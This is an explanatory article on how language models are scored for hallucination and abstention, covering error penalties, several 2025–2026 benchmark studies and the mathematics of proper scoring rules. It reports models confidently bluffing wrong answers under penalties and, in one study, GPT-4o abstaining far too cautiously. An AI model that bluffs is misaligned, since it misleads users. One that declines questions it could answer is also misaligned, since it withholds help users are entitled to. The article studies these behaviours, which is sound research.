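The 2025 preprint argues for stating the penalty in the test because no single value suits every use. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If the test doesn't state the penalty, the model has to guess the confidence threshold for answering, and a model that suits one threshold will do badly at another. Stating the penalty means one model can do best at every threshold. The preprint uses the term "behavioral calibration" for answering when the chance of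 being right is above the stated threshold and abstaining when it is below. A tester can check this from the right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

Stating the rules changed the comparison between the two OpenAI models. When the prompt told them to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered and got 21.8% right, while o4-mini got 20.2% right. Earlier, GPT-5-mini had declined questions that it could sometimes answer correctly, and under ordinary accuracy scoring, these counted as questions it couldn't answer.

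The main experiment in the *Nature* version tests a simple way to reduce hallucinations. A model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. The researchers tried this on four models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, both with and without telling the models how answers would be scored. Each cell below gives the result without the method and then with it.

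| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, errors stated to be free | Average score, errors stated to cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 71% → 73% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 50% → 51% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 49% → 51% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 46% → 47% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method helped every model when the prompt stated the scoring, but lowered the accuracy of all four when it didn't. A developer who cared about accuracy would therefore reject it in the second case. Part of this result follows from the design. When wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers replaced the agreement check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers, so the method no longer led to abstentions. That choice was fair, since a developer can adapt a method to the scoring only if the test states it. The experiment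 shows which method would score better under each kind of test, but it doesn't show that developers would then build more honest models.

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so abstaining on every question would have earned more.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the threshold unstated is closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. A model might therefore follow a stated threshold perfectly and still bluff in conversation. Their scheme also has only three outcomes, so an answer that begins "I would guess" gets the same score as one that sounds certain. It handles long answers poorly too, scoring a biography with one false date the same as one that is false throughout.

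### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has published scores with an error penalty since November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's benchmark, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without search tools. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and the grading model counts "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as wrong.

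If c is the number of right answers, p the partially correct ones, i the wrong ones and a the abstentions, the score is

100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so L is 1 and the threshold is 50%. Partially correct answers and abstentions score zero. Some hedged answers also count as abstentions. In one grading example, a reply says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, one of whom is correct, and the grader should mark it as not attempted.

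The score ranked the models differently than accuracy did. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy at launch, at 39% each, but GPT-5 got about half of the questions wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8, although it got only 36% right. Only 3 of the 36 models scored above zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would have come fourth. They suggest a future version could halve the penalty, which would lower the threshold to one in three.

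Scores are far higher now. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum effort setting with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The company warns against comparing scores on this 3,000-question version directly with the old ones. But it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the change of test can't account for the rise.

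The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, i/(p + i + a). It differs both from the share of all questions that the model gets wrong and from risk, the share of its answers that are wrong. Consider two invented models on a test of 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
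|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 20 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Abstained | 8 | 72 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 68 | 12 |
| Risk | 13% | 29% |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 10% |

Model B's hallucination rate is one sixth of model A's, yet a user who receives an answer from B is more than twice as likely to be misled. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it lacks the right answer, and B usually declines. A model that knows little can therefore get a low rate by declining most questions. Claude Fable 5.2 resembles model A. Its score and accuracy imply that it gets about 12% of all the questions wrong, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%.

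The rate can even rise when a model learns something. If model A learned the answer to one of the questions it had declined, it would have 81 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate would rise from 12/20 (60%) to 12/19 (63%). Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so model A's combined points from these two measures would fall from 10.00 to 9.94. The score with a penalty of 1 doesn't have this flaw and would rise from 68 to 69.

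The original AA-Omniscience prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't mention the penalty, so the test isn't open rubric in Kalai and colleagues' terms. A model that is 60% sure should answer under this scoring, but it might reasonably take the prompt to mean that it should abstain. A low score can thus come from a lack of knowledge, inaccurate confidence or a threshold for answering that differs from the one implied by the scoring. The penalty can influence models only if developers use the scores to train them or to choose between them, because a model can't respond during the test to a stake it hasn't been told about.

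Tests of this kind are spreading. Kalai and colleagues quote Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which reported that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to catch on. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes AA-Omniscience in its factuality section. Artificial Analysis has also added an option to decline to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for.

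### What a single penalty reveals

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer whether it is 51% or 99% sure, and abstain whether it is 49% sure or has no idea. So even if a model follows the scoring perfectly, its choice reveals only whether its confidence is above or below 50%.

Asking the same question under several penalties narrows down the model's confidence. If a model answers when the penalty for an error is 1 or 3 points but abstains when it is 9, its confidence should be between 75% and 90%. If it answers when the penalty is 9 but abstains when it is 1, no single probability fits its choices. Three penalties divide the probability scale into four ranges, and each additional penalty adds another. A tester can also combine many thresholds into one score for a stated probability.

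The choice of penalty can hide large differences between models. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first is 98% sure of 50 answers and 62% sure of the other 50, and both figures are accurate. The second is 80% sure of everything. With a penalty of 1, both should answer every question, and both score 60. With a penalty of 9, the first model should give only the 50 answers it is surest of. It gets 49 right and 1 wrong and scores 40. The second model should abstain throughout and scores 0. The first model would be much more useful to a hospital that needed reliable answers.

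## Whether models answer less when told that errors cost more

Testing a model under several penalties reveals its confidence only if the model answers fewer questions as the penalty rises. A penalty stated in a prompt doesn't force it to, because the model doesn't actually lose anything. Three studies from 2026 tested whether models respond to such prompts without training for the task. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies measured different things.

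### Penalties of up to 100 points

In Wang and colleagues' test, RiskEval, the prompt describes the model as an expert test-taker who gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "ABSTAIN" and a stated deduction for a wrong answer. The deduction ranges from 0.1 points, where a model should answer if it is at least 9% sure, to 100 points, where it should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. Only the deduction changes between prompts. Each prompt also asks for a confidence level, so the researchers could compare a model's stated confidence with its choice to answer or abstain. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (a subset of the GPQA science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

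The models answered nearly every question whatever the size of the penalty, even when a single error would wipe out the points from 100 right answers. Their stated confidence barely changed either, and it was no better calibrated when the penalty was large. When Wang and colleagues also told the models to use this confidence to decide whether to abstain, the results hardly changed.

The researchers measured how well a model's decisions matched its stated confidence. Each penalty sets a confidence threshold, and a model should answer when its stated confidence is above the threshold and abstain when it is below. "Policy consistency" is the share of decisions that follow this rule. "Regret" is the average number of points a model gives up by breaking the rule, assuming its stated confidence is correct. For example, a penalty of 10 sets the threshold at 91%. A model that says it is 70% sure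 and answers anyway can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 points. Abstaining would have earned 0, so its regret is 2.3. Dividing by 1 plus the penalty gives a normalized regret of 0.21, which is the gap between 70% and 91%.

Low regret isn't always a good result, because regret is calculated as if the model's stated confidence were accurate. Qwen3-Next-Thinking had the lowest regret of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam under high penalties. It got most of its answers wrong, but its stated confidence averaged 94%, which gave it little reason to abstain.

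The researchers also calculated what each model would have scored if a program had made the decision for it, discarding any answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. The table gives averages for two of the models at penalties of 10 or more. Each score is divided by 1 plus the penalty, so a model that answers everything scores its accuracy minus the threshold.

| Model and test | Stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Model's own score | Score with outside threshold |
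|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, Humanity's Last Exam | 51% | 0.479 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-nano, GPQA Diamond | 68% | 0.089 | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5-nano, GSM8K | 81% | 0.157 | 2% | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Humanity's Last Exam | 89% | 0.499 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA Diamond | 95% | 0.066 | 42% | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GSM8K | 99.5% | 0.018 | 93% | 0.019 | 0.030 |

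The improvement from −0.688 to −0.004 comes mostly from not answering. GPT-5-nano's average confidence on Humanity's Last Exam was 51% and the threshold was at least 91%, so the program discarded nearly all of its answers. A program that ignored the model and always abstained would have scored 0, which is higher than all ten models scored on that exam at these penalties, with or without the outside threshold.

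Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" they may be wrong but don't act on it. The results on Humanity's Last Exam are weak evidence for this because the models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated there, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.47 to 0.85 under high penalties. If a model reports 89% confidence when it is usually wrong, its stated confidence is little evidence that it can recognize its own errors.

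GPQA Diamond supports the claim better. GPT-5-nano was fairly well calibrated there, and its average confidence of 68% was far below the lowest of these thresholds. It could have avoided the losses by acting on its stated confidence, yet only one in 200 of its decisions agreed with the threshold. Even so, with the outside threshold, the largest gain any model made over never answering was 0.007.

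On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano's decisions about whether to answer were better than its stated confidence. It got nearly all of these problems right, but its stated confidence averaged only 81%. By the policy consistency measure it should have abstained almost every time, but it was right to answer, and applying the outside threshold slightly lowered its score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal probability may differ from the one it states, which would fit this result. It would not explain the other two tests, where the same model also answered nearly everything and lost points by doing so.

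The prompt may also have encouraged models to answer. After explaining the penalty, it includes the instruction "Provide your best answer in your own words". A model trained to follow instructions might treat this as the actual request and the scoring as background. The version with instructions to use confidence contained the same sentence, so the experiment can't rule this out.

### Whether confidence drives the decision to abstain

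Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a more favourable conclusion in their abstention study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models gave their final answer as a single digit, without reasoning at length first.

In phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option and corrected it for overconfidence. In a second pass, they also asked each model to state its confidence on a ten-step scale.

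Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt didn't mention a confidence threshold for answering, but it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although they all had one. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, more often on those where its phase 1 confidence had been low. The researchers fitted a curve to these choices to find the confidence at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. This threshold was 77% for GPT-4o and 38% for Gemma.

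Confidence predicted abstention much better than the alternatives, including the question's difficulty, its topic and how easily a search could find relevant text, but still only modestly. On a measure of fit where 0 means no better than guessing the average rate, confidence scored 0.11 for GPT-4o and difficulty, the next best, scored 0.02. GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything.

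To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed Gemma's activations in phase 3. They took 25 questions on which the model was confident and 25 on which it was not, and calculated the average difference in activations between the two sets. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions with no push, 67% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Most of the effect came with a shift in probability between the abstain option and the real answers.

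The experiment shows that something in these activations controls abstention, but it may not be confidence alone. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the difference between the sets probably also reflects Gemma's tendency to abstain, whatever the reason. The push also changed how many questions Gemma answered far more than how well it chose them. As the share it answered rose from 34% to 93%, its accuracy on those questions fell only from 59% to 54%.

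Phase 4 comes closest to stating a penalty for errors, though it involved no points. The prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently, answer if the rating was above a stated threshold, and otherwise output "5" to ask an "oracle" model for advice. The threshold varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose.

The models didn't follow the stated threshold exactly. A model that is 80% sure should answer when the threshold is below 80% and abstain when it is above. The last column of the table shows the threshold at which each model switched from answering to abstaining.

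| Model | Abstained in phase 2 | Fitted threshold in phase 2 | Switching point in phase 4 at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 76% |

DeepSeek's switching point was nearly right, but its decisions were noisy. At 20 points above the switching point, the fitted curve gives it only a 62% chance of abstaining. GPT-4o was far too cautious at this level of confidence, perhaps partly because of the oracle. The prompt described the oracle as knowing all the correct answers, and consulting it carried no penalty, so a model that optimized only for a correct answer would always consult it.

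The study also offers some evidence that a model's stated confidence can be sincere without being calibrated. In all four models, verbal confidence helped predict abstention in phases 2 and 4 even after the researchers controlled for token probability, though its contribution was tiny for DeepSeek in phase 4. This suggests that stated confidence can reflect something that guides a model's behaviour. But verbal confidence was worse than token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4o, it had an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance, compared with 0.75 for token probability.

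The evidence is limited because the two measures together left much of the abstention unexplained. Gemma's activations just before it answered in phase 1 predicted its later abstentions well even after the researchers accounted for both measures (AUROC 0.77). The researchers don't know what this extra information is, and asking the model for its confidence didn't reveal it.

### Abstaining more without obeying the threshold

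*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that a model that abstains often under a strict scoring rule may only be responding to the prompt's wording, not following the rule. To follow the rule, a model must treat abstaining as an available reply, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. A prompt that says "you may abstain" helps only with the first of these, but it alone can raise the abstention rate.

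Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, taken from three stages of training in each of four families (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters). The main comparison of wordings used 500 open-ended trivia questions. The prompt gave the rule that Kalai and colleagues used in *Nature*. Under this rule, the model should abstain if its chance of being right is below a certain percentage, and it receives that percentage of full credit for abstaining. In half of the conditions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

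| Stated threshold | Average abstention, rule alone | Average abstention with the added line |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

Adding the line at a threshold of 75% raised abstention by 71 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by about one point with the line and by more than five points without it. So under the rule alone, the models answered slightly more often as the rule became stricter.

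Other wordings of the 75% threshold gave very different results. When Moon stated it as a penalty of 3 points, average abstention was 24%. Two paraphrases of the rule gave 35% and 10%. A sentence that let the model say "I don't know" but mentioned no threshold gave 55%. A tester who tried only one of these prompts could have concluded that the models were reckless or cautious, depending on the prompt.

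The average rates don't show whether a model obeys the threshold on individual questions. Moon checks this without needing to know the model's confidence. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 75% should also decline it at 90%, as long as its confidence in the answer stays the same. Under the rule alone, the 12 versions broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40%. Some of these reversals may be consistent with the rule, because the stated threshold might have changed the models' confidence.

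With the added line, the models' decisions were nearly consistent because they declined almost everything. This could count as obeying the rule if a model believed that almost all of its answers had less than a 50% chance of being right. The final version of OLMo 3 declined about 97% of the questions at the 50% threshold. When Moon made it answer those questions, it got 32% of them right, so declining was the right choice for the group as a whole. But the group included answers that the model could have identified as likely to be right. When Moon measured confidence with P(True) and corrected it using graded answers, the 12 versions had more than 50% confidence on an average of 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the added line, they answered only 7%.

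A model might fail to follow the threshold because it can't estimate its chance of being right. To test this, Moon supplied the estimate. The prompt showed the model a question and its own answer, gave the answer's chance of being correct (for example, 80%), stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 80%, the model should give the answer when the threshold is 50% and abstain when it is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. A model that responds gradually to the threshold would also score well below 1, but not this low.

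The models did somewhat better when Moon gave them only the numbers, without the question or answer. The average rose to 0.18, and one version of Tulu 3 reached 0.51. Some models seem to have relied partly on their own view of the answer, even when the prompt told them how likely it was to be right. For Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, their own P(True) affected the decision about as much as the supplied probability did.

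Understanding the rule didn't guarantee following it either. Among the larger open models that Moon tested, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with a supplied probability and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when they had to judge their own answers with the added line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only 3.4 points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 points for Phi-4. Both could have abstained much more, since Qwen3-14B was declining about two thirds of the questions and Phi-4 about 40%.

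### How the three results fit together

A model can use its confidence to decide whether to answer and still ignore the penalty for errors. Suppose it always abstains when it is less than 40% sure. Given three questions on which it is 30%, 60% and 95% sure, it will decline the first and answer the other two, whether an error loses 1 point or 100. Kumaran and colleagues' phase 2 would correctly show that the model's confidence guides its decisions, and RiskEval would correctly show no response to risk, because the model's threshold doesn't change with the penalty.

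A stated threshold did change behaviour in phase 4. One difference is that Kumaran and colleagues gave their models a direct instruction, with the threshold stated as a percentage and the steps spelled out. Under RiskEval's scoring, a model has to work out for itself that a penalty of 10 calls for 91% confidence, then estimate its confidence and compare the two. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Moon also stated the threshold as a percentage and the small models didn't follow it. One of the paraphrases, which told the model to answer only if it was more than 75% sure, produced less abstention than the version with penalty points.

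As Moon reports, Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* that leading models refused more multiple-choice questions as the stated penalty for wrong answers grew, but not in the way that would have earned the most points. The models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. This suggests that part of the difficulty is doing all three at once.

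The format of the answer matters too. In the DeepMind study, abstaining was option 5 in a list and took one digit, just like answering. In RiskEval and in most of Moon's conditions, a model had to give a special word or phrase instead of the usual attempt at the question. Moon's added line shows how much the available replies can matter, but it both names "I abstain" and rules out longer replies, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Multiple choice alone isn't enough to produce abstention, since the models in RiskEval kept answering on GPQA Diamond, which is also a multiple-choice test.

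A model may misuse abstention even when abstaining is easy. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions in phase 4 when the stated threshold was only 10%. With four options, at least one must have a probability of 25% or more, so a model that obeyed this threshold would never have abstained. GPT-4o responded to changes in the threshold, but it was far too cautious to begin with.

The choice of models and prompts also made the DeepMind results look more typical than they may be. Kumaran and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in phase 2. With the phase 4 prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. These results were much like those of the models in RiskEval. The researchers then had another model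 write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. This is a reasonable way to study how abstention works once it occurs, but it gives little evidence of how often an ordinary prompt would produce it.

Larger commercial models probably respond to penalties more than Moon's small ones do. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the four leading models of late 2025 abstained more as the stated threshold rose. GPT-5 got 50% of the questions right when the prompt said that errors carried no penalty. If it had answered everything at that accuracy with a penalty of 9, it would have averaged −4 points per question. It averaged −1.34, according to the figures that Moon quotes, so it must have declined many questions. The other three averaged between −1.50 and −1.01, so all four still answered too many questions. All four now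 have successors, and the leading models of late 2026 may fall short by a different amount.

Larger models don't reliably abstain more when the rule gets stricter, however. In Moon's tests, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 averaged 0.33 points per question at the 75% threshold with the rule alone, while all 12 of the small versions scored below zero. The larger model scored well because it was accurate on the questions it chose to answer. Its abstention rate changed little, falling from 40% to 37% as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%.

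### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't apply a threshold reliably, a program can do so by obtaining a confidence for each answer and withholding answers below the threshold. This is an alternative to the wager, because the model never has to respond to a stake. In RiskEval, this method usually scored higher than the model's own decisions about whether to answer.

Moon tried a more careful version of the outside threshold, using P(True) corrected with graded answers. With this method, the models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With only the added line in the prompt, they answered between 7% and 9% at every threshold. The outside threshold scored higher for all 12 versions at 50%, but there was no clear difference on average at 75%. At 90% its advantage was very small on the partial-credit scale, because there is little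 to gain when abstaining already scores 0.9 points.

P(True) wasn't clearly better than the models at choosing which questions to answer. Moon compared the answers the models chose to give with an equal number of answers with the highest P(True), and the accuracy was similar. The gain at 50% probably came from answering more questions. The models could pick out some answers that were likely to be right, but they didn't adjust how many they gave.

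The correction requires graded answers to questions like those the model will be asked. In a separate test on the released version of OLMo 3 with a threshold of 75%, the method without any correction scored far below never answering. It still scored below never answering when Moon had 100 graded questions for the correction, and slightly above it with 200. Moon also fitted the correction on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and applied it to those in PopQA, on which the models were less accurate than their P(True) suggested. At a threshold of 75%, the program answered 29% of the PopQA questions and did worse than both the added line and never answering. A company that wants its model to answer only when it is 75% sure would therefore need a few hundred graded examples of the questions its own users ask, and new ones when those questions change.

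## Scoring rules under which an honest report earns most

A penalty for errors reveals only whether a model's confidence is above or below one threshold. To learn the probability itself, a tester can ask the model for a number and award points based on that number and the outcome. This encourages honesty only if the formula is right, and some reasonable-looking formulas award more points for exaggeration.

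### A natural rule that fails

Suppose a model states a confidence c. It gains c − 0.5 points if its answer is right and loses c − 0.5 points if it is wrong. This looks fair, since a model that says 90% stands to gain or lose 0.4 points and one that says 50% risks nothing. But take a model that thinks its answer has a 70% chance of being right. If it says 70%, it expects

0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08 points.

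If it claims to be certain, it expects

0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20 points.

A model that has probability p of being right and reports confidence c has an expected score of (2p − 1)(c − 0.5) points. When p is above 50%, the expected score rises linearly with c, so the best report is 100% even if p is only 51%. When p is below 50%, the best report is 0%.

The rule is equivalent to deducting the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) from half a point. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives an example in which scoring by distance favours an absurd report. An urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone draws one at random. A person who gives each colour a probability of one third is off by 2/3 on the colour drawn and by 1/3 on each of the others, for a total of 4/3. A person who gives all three colours a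 probability of zero is off by only 1 and so scores better whichever ball is drawn, even though one of the three colours must come out.

### Three rules that work

A scoring rule is proper if, whatever p is, no report has a higher expected score than c = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. The expected score is

p × (points if right) + (1 − p) × (points if wrong).

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least to I. J. Good in 1952. Some recent training rewards for language models are not proper. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, name two, one based on the absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and the other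 based on the risk-coverage curve.

In this definition, p is the model's own probability, so a model that maximizes its expected points should report p, even if p is wrong.

The Brier score deducts (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. The expected deduction is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and (c − p)² is zero when c = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

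The log score is ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Both are negative unless the model was certain and right. The expected score is p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), and its slope as c changes is

p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c) = (p − c)/(c(1 − c)).

The expected score rises with c while c is below p and falls once c is above p, so it peaks only at c = p.

The spherical score, which is less common, gives c/√(c² + (1 − c)²) for a right answer and (1 − c)/√(c² + (1 − c)²) for a wrong one. These two scores are the coordinates of an arrow of length 1 that points from the origin toward (c, 1 − c). The expected score is the length of the arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p) times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is largest when the arrows point the same way, which happens only when c = p.

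### The recipe behind them

All three rules follow a recipe that Gneiting and Raftery credit to McCarthy and Savage, who published versions of it in 1956 and 1971. Take any function G that is strictly convex (its curve bends upwards) between 0 and 1, and write G′ for its slope. Then award

G(c) + (1 − c)G′(c) for a right answer and G(c) − cG′(c) for a wrong one.

If a model's probability is p and it reports c, its expected score is G(c) + (p − c)G′(c). This is the height at p of the line tangent to the curve G at c. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point where they touch, so the model's expected score is at most G(p), and it reaches G(p) only if the model reports p. A misreport lowers the expected score by the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent line at p.

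| Rule | Points if right | Points if wrong | G(p), the expected score from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −p(1 − p) |
| Log | ln c | ln(1 − c) | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) |
| Spherical | c/√(c² + (1 − c)²) | (1 − c)/√(c² + (1 − c)²) | √(p² + (1 − p)²) |

For a yes-or-no question, Gneiting and Raftery's version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score.

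Conversely, every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function, apart from some technical exceptions involving infinite scores. Under any scoring rule, the expected score from a fixed report is a straight line in p. If the rule is proper, the expected score from an honest report equals the highest of these lines at every p, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex.

### A probability as a menu of bets

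A tester can also build a proper rule from the answer-or-abstain bets in penalty tests. At threshold t, such a bet earns 1 point for a right answer and loses t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, so it is worth taking when p is above t. The tester offers this bet at every threshold from 0 to 1. The model states one confidence, c, and a program accepts for it every bet with a threshold up to c.

The tester still has to decide how much each bet counts. If the weight is 2(1 − t), a bet wins 2(1 − t) or loses 2t. Adding up the accepted bets gives

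- ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer
- −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c² for a wrong answer

This is the Brier score plus one point for being right. Damani and colleagues use the same reward in training. The extra point doesn't depend on c, so it doesn't change which confidence is best to report.

The table illustrates this with ten bets, each given a tenth of the weight, and shows what each is worth to a model that is 70% sure.

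| Threshold | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Expected gain at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 35% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 45% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 55% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 65% | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| 85% | 0.03 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 0.19 | −0.05 |

If the model reports 70%, the program accepts the first seven bets, which are exactly the ones worth taking. If it reports 80%, the program also accepts the bet at 75%, which loses 0.01 points on average. If it reports 60%, the program skips the bet at 65% and misses an expected gain of 0.01 points.

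These bets are equivalent to the contracts in the first section. A model that buys a $1 contract on an answer for t dollars gains 1 − t dollars if the answer is right and loses t dollars if it is wrong. The rule above amounts to offering the model two contracts at every price, and its stated confidence is the highest price at which it will buy.

Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no outcome is a menu of this kind, with its own weights on the thresholds. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof in both directions. A misreport lowers the model's expected score by the sum of its expected losses on the bets with thresholds between its true probability and its stated one. If every range of thresholds has some weight, every misreport lowers the expected score, so the rule is strictly proper. A test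 with a single penalty has all its weight on one threshold. It is proper but not strictly proper, because all reports on the same side of the threshold earn the same score.

Levinstein uses the theorem to explain why anyone should prefer one proper rule to another. In his example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her payoff is −1 in rain and −2 in dry weather if she takes it, and −4 in rain and 0 in dry weather if she leaves it at home. She should take the umbrella if her probability of rain is above 40%, so an error in that probability hurts her only if it puts her on the wrong side of 40%. Someone who doesn't yet know which decisions will depend on a probability can average the losses from such errors over the possible thresholds, and the result is a proper scoring rule.

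The three standard rules correspond to different expectations about the decisions a reported probability will guide. Offering equal numbers of contracts at every price gives the Brier score. Offering contracts at each price t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which puts most of them near 0 and 1, gives the log score. Offering more contracts at prices near 1/2 than near 0 or 1 can give the spherical score. In Levinstein's examples, a person buying fire insurance needs to distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%, so something like the log score fits, at least until the probabilities become too small to affect any decision. Most decisions about rain depend on whether it is more likely than not, so the spherical score fits them better.

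In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to language models. They treat the threshold as a user's tolerance for errors and average the points over all users. This gives the Brier-type reward above if every tolerance is equally common, and a log-type reward if extreme tolerances dominate. Tan and colleagues prove that any non-negative continuous weighting of the answer-or-abstain bets gives a proper rule, as long as the total gains stay finite.

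A seemingly neutral choice of weights can make a scoring rule penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. If each answer-or-abstain bet counts equally in its original form, with 1 point for a right answer and a loss of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, a model that reports confidence c scores c in total when right and c + ln(1 − c) when wrong. It can gain at most 1 point, but its possible loss is unlimited. If the true probability is 70%, reporting 80% loses 0.022 points on average compared with an honest report, and reporting 60% loses 0.014. Tan and colleagues describe such rules as having an "underconfidence bias". An honest report still earns the most on average, but a model that can't judge its probability exactly loses less by erring on the low side.

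### Certainty-based marking

Some examinations use certainty-based marking, a method Tony Gardner-Medwin developed at University College London. Students give each answer a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3.

| Certainty level | Marks if right | Marks if wrong | Average marks at probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 |

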